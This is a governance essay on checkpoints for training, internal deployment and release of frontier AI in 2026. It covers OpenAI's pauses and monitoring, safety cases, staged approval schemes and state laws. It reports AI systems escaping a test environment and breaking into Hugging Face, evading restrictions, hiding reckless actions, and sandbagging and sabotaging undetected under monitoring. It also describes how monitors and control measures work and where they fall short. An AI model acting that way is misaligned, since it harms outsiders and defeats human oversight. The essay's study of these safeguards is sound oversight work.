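In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model may run programs and use tools thousands of times, often before it has completed its safety training, so the training itself can cause harm outside the company. A reviewer therefore needs to know which systems the model can access as well as how much compute it has used. OpenAI based its 2026 monitoring rules on tools and capability.

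### OpenAI's August 2026 pause and monitoring rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that in July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The second was that early evidence suggested Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

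OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different periods:

- Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During that time it strengthened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring.
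- It put its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold. Before proceeding, it wanted smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight.
- It kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until engineers had moved them to environments that met its strictest security standard. Safety and alignment work moved first.

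The hold on the largest run is the closest of these to a training checkpoint, because OpenAI named the decision and described the evidence it wanted. OpenAI did not publish a test score that would allow the run to start or say who would approve it, so readers of the August statement could not have predicted when the run would start.

The new monitoring rules were more precise. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Sol was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident. After 7 August, OpenAI extended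 monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including outside training and evaluation.

Monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a model generates at each step. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

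This rule requires a justification for continuing the run, which is right when the run may be attacking its own cluster. But the two periods together allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and a software agent can do a lot in that time. For the most serious alerts, a developer could have the system suspend the run immediately and let staff restart it after they have reviewed the alert.

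OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference means using a model to generate output, rather than updating its weights. If half of a run's compute went to inference and OpenAI monitored all of it, monitoring would add about 10% to the run's total compute. That is expensive, so a research lead under pressure has a reason to ask for exceptions. Second-line staff should approve any exceptions, and auditors should later compare the list of monitored runs with the list of runs that took place.

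### When and why training resumed

OpenAI paused training again in September. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported on 29 September that the company had paused training of its latest models, as reports grew of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) likewise reported that the restart followed tighter security and a ban on internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day as the announcement, described offline training environments, several layers of isolation, and a large effort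 in which the company's strongest models attacked the barriers.

The announcement gives a date by which frontier reinforcement learning in general had restarted, but it does not establish that the run on hold in August was among the work that resumed. The evidence also doesn't cover all of the August conditions. Attacks on the barriers can help validate the safeguards, but they reveal little about whether a model would try to escape. OpenAI had also wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest run went ahead. For such a restart, a checkpoint record should list each original condition with the evidence that met it or the name of the person who waived it.

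### OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026 (between the August pause and the October restart), says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

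*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes the guidelines in detail and says that OpenAI was already applying them and expected to revise them. The table below assigns the main items to the three lines. This assignment is an interpretation and does not come from OpenAI.

| What the guidelines ask for | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Check training data and graders, repair faulty environments, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour | First line: the training team |
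| Harden the sandboxes and the research infrastructure around them, and attack them continuously to find weaknesses | First line builds the defences; second-line testers who did not build them carry out the attacks |
| Keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity in training, evaluation and internal use | First line keeps the records; the third line relies on them later |
| Monitor for known kinds of misbehaviour, and pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | First line operates the system; second line sets the deadlines and alert levels |
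| Have another staff member write a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and have the training team answer it | Second line writes the report; first line replies |
| Give each senior reviewer a veto over the run | Split between the first and second lines |
| Hold the senior leaders in charge of the run accountable for the safety case and for incident response, including in their performance reviews | First line |
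| Prepare to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the safety case | First line carries out the pause; second line can demand it |
| Open the safety case to internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to verify it | The oversight committee and the third line |
| Trace where a misaligned model's output went, for example into training data or grading | First line, with second-line review |
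| Investigate the cause of serious misalignment through experiments, publish the findings and notify affected outsiders | First line runs the experiments; second line challenges the conclusions; senior management publishes them |

The senior reviewers are the head of the research division or a research vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. In Schuett's scheme, research leaders and the chief scientist belong to the first line, so only the head of safety is clearly in the second. That may be enough, because any one reviewer can stop a run. But the strength of the head of safety's veto depends on who can overrule it and on whether the head of safety can refuse a run without risking their job.

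The dissent report is a good way to give objections a fixed place in the evidence pack. Its author must come from outside the project for it to count as independent challenge, and must also feel safe writing it. In October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and two colleagues wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme. They say the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak and left employees unsure what conduct the company still permitted. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but such fear would weaken any dissent report, however good the template.

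The September guidelines pause a run automatically when nobody acknowledges an alert, whereas the 30-minute rule in August required teams to show that the alert was false. Under the September rule alone, a tired engineer can acknowledge an alert with one click and leave the run going. A developer should keep both rules, so that an unacknowledged alert automatically pauses the run and the team still has to show that an acknowledged alert is false.

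The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, so the decision to start pretraining still needs its own checkpoint. The safety case for that decision would depend mainly on forecasts, protection of the weights and the fixed review points. It would have to change as tests of saved copies replace the forecasts.

### The cost of pausing alone

A developer may have good evidence for a pause and still object that less careful rivals will use the time to overtake it. Anthropic makes this argument in its 2026 policy. If one company pauses while others continue without strong protections, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

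The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Three commitments depend on what competitors do. Two concern models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One of these is the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, which lapses once the company no longer believes its lead is significant. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs. The third commitment applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily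 delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation described in the argument about racing. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. A reviewer at a training checkpoint would have trouble using any of these commitments to stop a run, since the research lead could reply that a rival's progress is uncertain.

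OpenAI answered the objection in practice by pausing. ABC News quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic, its main rival, did not follow at once. It said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which added that neither company was stopping. By December, OpenAI was also arguing that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. It proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It left open where the first threshold should lie.

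In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei nevertheless wants the industry to slow down, and proposes legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. Amodei also argues that responsible practices spread because recruits and customers favour the companies that adopt them, which is a reason to doubt that acting alone is futile. Anthropic committed by itself to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the industry. This sequence fits Amodei's theory, but doesn't prove that Anthropic's commitment influenced the accord.

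The objection is also much weaker against a short pause than against an indefinite one. Two weeks is about 13% of the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cite as the typical gap between major releases. That is a real setback, but a company can recover from it, unlike a permanent halt. The strength of the objection also depends on the type of risk. If a rival's model would give the same dangerous advice to the public, one company's delay may prevent little harm. But if a model might break out of the company's own cluster, a pause prevents that escape and the harm it would do to outsiders, whatever rivals do.

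A research lead who wants to continue for competitive reasons should have to make the argument in the evidence pack, naming the rival, estimating the competitive lead at stake and stating how long the safety work would take. The finance chief could estimate the cost of waiting by modelling a 90-day delay, as Sharma suggests. The board committee, which does not have to meet the research lead's schedule, can then decide whether avoiding that cost justifies the risk of continuing.

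## Approving a new model for use inside the company

Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to keep some of their most advanced systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. A review before public release comes too late to cover the first weeks of internal use, and it never happens for a model that stays inside the company.

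### Why internal use is a separate decision

The version that staff use may lack the public version's safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give researchers a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request. The internal version may also be able to read private code, change experimental programs and start training runs. Employees can rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems that call on one another with little human involvement. Tests of the public version, with its filters and narrow permissions, are therefore weak evidence about the internal one, even when both use the same weights.

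The most serious worry is that a model used inside the company could compromise the next one. Stix and colleagues consider a company that uses a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, for AI research. The model could corrupt training data, plant hidden flaws in its successors or undermine safety research while appearing to do good work. By the time the company switches off access to the model, a flaw may already be in a successor. Anthropic's policy describes a similar danger, that models in heavy use at AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

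Internal use also has no natural launch date. Engineers can retrain an internal model, connect it to another system or give another team access without any customer noticing a new version. The company therefore has to trigger checkpoints based on its own records of who and what can use the model.

### What internal use revealed after the tests

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before staff used it widely. The system card, a document on the model's tests and behaviour, includes a section on an alignment assessment before internal deployment. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card, says Anthropic introduced a 24-hour testing window for this model. Until the window closed, the model was unavailable in tools that would let it act on its own. A team from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about twelve assessments in parallel and found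 no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. An early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026.

The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's reliability led the company to use it broadly, often with more permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Earlier versions of it, in rare cases, seemed to hide that they had done so.

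A short test can easily miss rare reckless behaviour. Suppose a model does something reckless once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching it. If 3,000 employees then give the model 50 tasks a day each, the model will act recklessly about 15 times a day. A clean result from a 24-hour test can justify a small, closely watched trial, but it is weak evidence of how often rare failures will occur in wide use.

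OpenAI ran a trial of this kind in 2026 and had to stop it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it posted a result on a public website despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but outsiders had already copied the method into their own work.

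OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

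This is close to a proper staged approval, because OpenAI limited access, paused it when the evidence changed and tested the remedy before restoring access. The replay was weak evidence, though, because it covered a small set of known failures and the model does not always repeat the same mistake in the same situation. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may then let the session continue. That user belongs to the first line and wants the task finished, so second-line staff should also receive serious alerts and have the power to keep a session stopped.

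In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz welcomes the pause but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer for a model that breaks restrictions whenever it can. This objection matters most when a company wants to extend the model's permissions. A better monitor may justify resuming a small trial, but before granting more permissions, reviewers should also want evidence that the model now tries to break restrictions less often.

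### Proposals from Stix and colleagues and from IAPS

Stix and colleagues propose two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test a system before internal use, set access limits and controls, and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, decide whether the company may use the system, and write the policy on who may use it and for what. The board's members could be independent experts or, for systems that raise national security concerns, government officials.

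IAPS focuses on documentation. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report each time they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, and to argue why it is safe to deploy.

Neither proposal uses the three lines, but their tasks fit into them fairly easily.

| Proposal | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| **Stix and colleagues:** extend the company's safety policy to internal use, and test for scheming and for the ability to evade control before access begins | First line runs the tests and applies the safeguards; second line challenges the results |
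| Write a usage policy that names which staff and which AI systems may use the model, and under what conditions | Second line drafts the policy; first line builds the access controls; third line compares them with actual access |
| Set up an oversight process in which a separate board decides on internal use | The Overseeing Board decides, so it belongs to none of the three lines; third line audits the process |
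| Share test results, a system card and the usage policy with selected staff and government agencies before internal use | First line prepares the documents; second line checks them for omissions; senior management shares them |
| Agree emergency plans with governments, tied to a safety case | First line maintains and rehearses the plans; second line challenges their assumptions |
| **Maheshwari and colleagues:** write a risk report with a safety argument for each substantially more capable or riskier internal model | First line writes the report; second line looks for weaknesses in the argument |
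| Track set indicators for each combination of threat and risk factor, mainly for the most capable or riskiest internal model | First line supplies the measurements; second line chooses the indicators |
| Send indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence | Second-line security and compliance staff |

The Internal Deployment Team has too many jobs because it would report on access controls that it had built. A company could have the first line build the controls and have people who took no part in that work report on them. The Overseeing Board is better placed to be neutral, but Stix and colleagues accept that even an external board's strength depends on how well it is protected from people who might disband or overrule it.

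Other industries have long required approval before a product reaches the market. In the United States, a company that wants to test an unregistered pesticide must first get an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency, and must submit the results of earlier toxicity tests to do so. The rules for test marketing a new chemical include a maximum number of people who may receive it. Stix and colleagues draw on that limit for their usage policies. It suits an AI trial well because an auditor can check a limit of twenty named users against an access log in minutes.

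To work as a checkpoint, the IAPS proposal needs to require a finished report before the company grants access to a model. Without this requirement, a developer could deploy the model and write the report a month later, when staff already depend on the model and may not want to hear that it is unsafe. Someone outside the deploying team should also decide whether a model counts as "substantially" more capable.

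### A staged approval

The scheme below combines these proposals with what Anthropic and OpenAI learned. It is a reconstruction that no developer has published in this form. As in the scheme for the three main decisions, the second line must agree at every stage, and only a board committee can overrule its refusal.

| Stage | Access | Evidence | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test group | About twenty named testers, working in isolated environments without passwords to company systems | Tests for scheming, sabotage and evasion of restrictions; a check of the access limits; a rehearsal of shutting the model off | The head of the deploying team signs. A security reviewer and a safety researcher from outside the project must agree. |
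| Wide staff use | Most employees, through the company's assistant and coding tools, with a person approving risky actions | Every serious alert from the test group and what happened next; replays of real staff tasks; tests of the misuse filters; proof that monitoring covers every tool | The head of the deploying team signs. The chief risk officer must agree. |
| Autonomous agents with high permissions | Agents that can change important code, start training runs or direct other agents without a person approving each step | A safety case for each permission; attacks on the monitoring; the measured time from alert to shutdown; evidence that earlier failures have become rarer | The executive who owns the affected system signs. The chief risk officer must agree, and the board committee sees the safety case before access begins. |

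The test group exists partly to produce evidence. Twenty testers who each give the model 50 tasks a day will complete 14,000 tasks in two weeks. If the model does something reckless once in 10,000 tasks, they have about a 75% chance of seeing it, compared with 10% in the 1,000-task test. This assumes that monitoring detects the behaviour and that the testers' work resembles what other staff will do later. The group should therefore include people with long, frustrating assignments. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble on difficult tasks.

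Once a model moves to wide use inside the company, thousands of employees will paste in customer data, confidential plans and passwords, often without thinking of themselves as testers. Reviewers should therefore look closely at what the model can send outside the company and at whether staff can switch off a safeguard that slows them down. A helpful-only version should stay out of wide use. The company can give named researchers access to it for a fixed period, with a written reason, and treat any other use as a breach.

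The company should approve an autonomous agent's permissions one at a time. An agent that can edit the next model's training data poses much more risk than one that can fix a spelling mistake in a document, even if both use the same weights. The approval should also limit how many agents may run at once. If an agent will work on training data, the second line should ask how people will check its work without relying on the same model.

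Internal audit does not sign off at any of these stages. It can compare the approved access list with the access agents actually have. The most useful thing to look for is an agent whose permissions grew after approval, because an engineer who adds one more password to finish a job may move the agent to a new stage without noticing.

### OpenAI's November 2026 account

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document from 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, including the move from research to internal deployment.

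OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Internal deployment starts when employees can use the model for ordinary work outside the isolated environment, for example through the staff version of ChatGPT. The model may then have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and gives more weight to alignment, safeguards and monitoring at this stage.

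Before using a new model internally, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of staff work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons, configured as they are for the public. Codex users must generally turn on Auto-Review, which sends potentially dangerous actions back to the user. At this stage, OpenAI monitors all of the frontier model's output, especially for attempts to take data out of the company.

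These tests and safeguards closely match the evidence for wide staff use in the scheme above. The sign-off is less clear. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage and that a board committee oversees those decisions. Because the group's examination is optional, a head of product who wants the model quickly has little reason to request it.

Stopping a model is a separate problem from noticing what it does. At the research stage, a central system called Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, a training agent exploited a weakness in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take about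 900 actions in that time, compared with three or four in 35 seconds. Before a company gives internal agents high permissions, it should run a drill to measure the whole delay, including the time staff spend deciding whether to give the order to stop.

Running many agents at once makes the delay worse. OpenAI mentions a research project in which 10,000 agents worked together on a famous problem about the motion of fluids. If a company ran that many agents on its own systems, no human team could inspect each action, and a limit that looked safe for one agent could fail when thousands acted under it together.

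OpenAI's older policies are narrower. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Frontier Governance Framework covers only some internal use, and only for risks that result from a model circumventing oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for continued development and internal use. A checkpoint based on this framework alone would leave out the serious harm an employee could cause by deliberately misusing a helpful-only model, since that doesn't require the model to evade anyone.

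### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The rule covers risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research and development.

This is a duty to report after the decision, and it does not require anyone to approve the model before staff use it. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" deployment decisions, which could include internal ones, but the policy does not define "relevant". Anthropic also promises to use its periodic risk reports to review internal deployments made between reports.

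The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, which may come well after staff gain access, so a company that takes longer to recognise the risk also gets longer to publish. Anthropic (2026) dated its risk analysis of Mythos Preview 7 April, 42 days after the first internal use. Under the current wording, this would comply with the rule if Anthropic made its determination on or after 8 March. Counting from the first day of internal use would prevent late recognition from extending the deadline and give the assessors a reason to begin early.

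The rule also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic includes in the equivalent rule for public releases. The difference makes some sense, because a company knows its employees better than it knows its customers. But some employees may have access to a version without filters, and one such version would be enough for a person planning serious harm.

The promise to publish is still useful because staff have reason to be careful when they know outsiders will read their reasoning, and an auditor can compare the published analysis with what the company believed when it granted access. Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview was a stronger control on the decision itself because it came before the decision. The policy would be firmer if it required such a test before staff get access to any comparable model and named the person who could refuse access.

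### What companies reported in 2025

Company practice varied widely in 2025. That year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, published answers from OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the safety testing they required before broad internal deployment. One company reported no formal risk management requirements, while another reported the same effort for internal and external deployment. Companies also differed on whether outside evaluators finished their tests before or after staff began using a model broadly.

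When asked about testing, OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models and said it had no such models at the time. It referred back to that answer when asked about particular safeguards for internal use. OpenAI therefore did not say what it required of models below the Critical level. The November 2026 account is far more specific.

Other companies gave more detail about safeguards. Some restricted helpful-only models to staff who applied with a legitimate research need, and limited how long they had access. One reported keeping logs of all inputs and outputs from internal use for at least 30 days. Logs are essential for later audits, but 30 days is short. If logs were deleted after 30 days, an auditor who reviews decisions every quarter would have none for about two thirds of the quarter.

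These descriptions come from the companies themselves and predate the incidents of 2026, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current practice.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules all affect internal use, but none requires a company to get a regulator's permission first. Kwon and Casper compared the three in January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
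|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Explicitly covered | Explicitly covered | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Unclear trigger | No definition of "extensively" | No definition of "extensively" | Boundaries untested; an exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research |
| Regular duties | Quarterly summary of internal-use risks; yearly review of the company's safety framework | The same | A safety framework; a detailed report when the model goes on the market |
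| Changes to the system | No definition of which changes require an early update | The same | New assessment after a material change, with the developer judging what is material |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required throughout the model's life |

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. By April 2026 the two acts had substantially identical text, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), so a developer can largely prepare for both at once. Kwon and Casper found some differences that still matter to a compliance team: New York requires developers to register, while California protects certain employees who report dangers.

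California's law comes closest to a checkpoint where it requires a developer's published framework to explain how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The law doesn't specify whether use by twenty testers, 500 employees, or a single agent running day and night on the training cluster would count. It also lets the company choose who reviews the evidence and what result would prevent the use. A developer could define "extensively" in its own framework, for example as any use outside a named test group or any use of an agent that can start a training run.

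A company could report in one quarterly summary that it had approved a model for a test group, give the model access to the training cluster a week later, and not have to report that change for nearly three months. The lack of a requirement to report system changes sooner is therefore a serious gap. Regulators also receive summaries rather than the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify them. Internal audit could partly make up for this by comparing each summary with the access records before the company sends it.

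It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Kwon and Casper read it as covering a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with only a narrow research exemption. The IAPS guide is more cautious and notes that the act does not explicitly specify whether the duties for powerful general-purpose models extend to internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. A developer would be unwise to rely on the research exemption for a model that also writes production code or handles customer data, since that model is no longer used only for research.

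The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the main US federal proposal that Kwon and Casper examined, had the largest gap. Its enforcement provisions applied only when a company released a system externally, so a developer could have avoided them by not releasing its most dangerous model.

### Research speed and risk

The case for fast internal access is strong. A developer that automates part of its own research may improve its next model sooner, and Stix and colleagues expect this to help the leading companies pull further ahead. Safety researchers also need the new model to study its failures. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model both showed problems in use that testing had missed, so a long delay before anyone uses a model would postpone some of the best evidence about it.

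Staff can keep using the previous model while a new one is tested, so waiting loses the company only the new model's added benefit. Suppose the new model would speed up research by 20% compared with the old one. If most employees wait two weeks while a small group tests it, the company loses 20% of two weeks' progress, or a little under three days. Anthropic's 24-hour window was shorter, about 2% of the six weeks between first internal use and announcement.

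The more a new model would speed up research, the more progress the company loses by waiting to use it. If the model would double the pace of research, the same wait sets research back two weeks, and managers will press hard to shorten it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow as models become more capable. The models a company is most eager to use are therefore likely to be the ones that most need the trial.

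Granting a model's permissions in stages is a better way to save time than shortening its tests. A company can give safety researchers access on the first day, let other staff use the model for drafting and analysis soon afterwards, and withhold the model's permission to start training runs or edit training data. Most employees would barely notice this restriction. It is most limiting in automated AI research, where the potential gain is greatest, but a mistake the model made there could also pass into the next model and remain after the company withdrew the first.

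## Approving a public release

OpenAI has published one of the most detailed procedures of any developer for approving public releases, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025). In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. More changes followed the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) called them a rewrite, though OpenAI wrote only that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together.

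OpenAI still applied the 2025 thresholds when it released Astra in September 2026. At the end of that month, it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, so Version 2 remains the best published guide to how the company approves a release.

### OpenAI's path from test results to launch

The procedure covers any launch of a model that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless an existing report on safeguards deals with the risk. Launches include some changes to existing models, such as letting customers train a model further or publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so a product team cannot exempt itself.

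1. Staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get past the refusals.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.
3. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk and the weaknesses in the evidence.
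4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different launch conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts the residual risk and decides whether to launch. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

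The procedure doesn't require the committee to see either report before the launch. A reversal after the launch can still limit the damage if OpenAI hosts the model, but it comes too late if the company has published the weights.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it is vague about the level of assurance. That is a fair criticism of step 4, because two reviewers could follow the rules, read the same Safeguards Report, and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

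The Frontier Governance Framework adds a firmer rule that OpenAI will not deploy a covered model with unacceptable residual risk unless further safeguards reduce that risk sufficiently. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A launch can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so the evidence pack should address both.

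### What the High and Critical thresholds require

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
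| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before release. A model rated High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, however, the specific guidelines list only security controls, since the main danger arises inside the company.

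At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Astra was the first model to test this rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced only a partial pause in August, although the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 28 August the company restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had put on hold earlier that month. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and found its safeguards sufficient for release, and it launched the model two days later.

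The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

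The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, so the release also depended on separate filters and monitoring. In tests designed to tempt models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

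But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI launched Astra with monitors that read this reasoning. A second-line reviewer should have asked whether the case for release would still hold if those monitors missed a deliberate attack.

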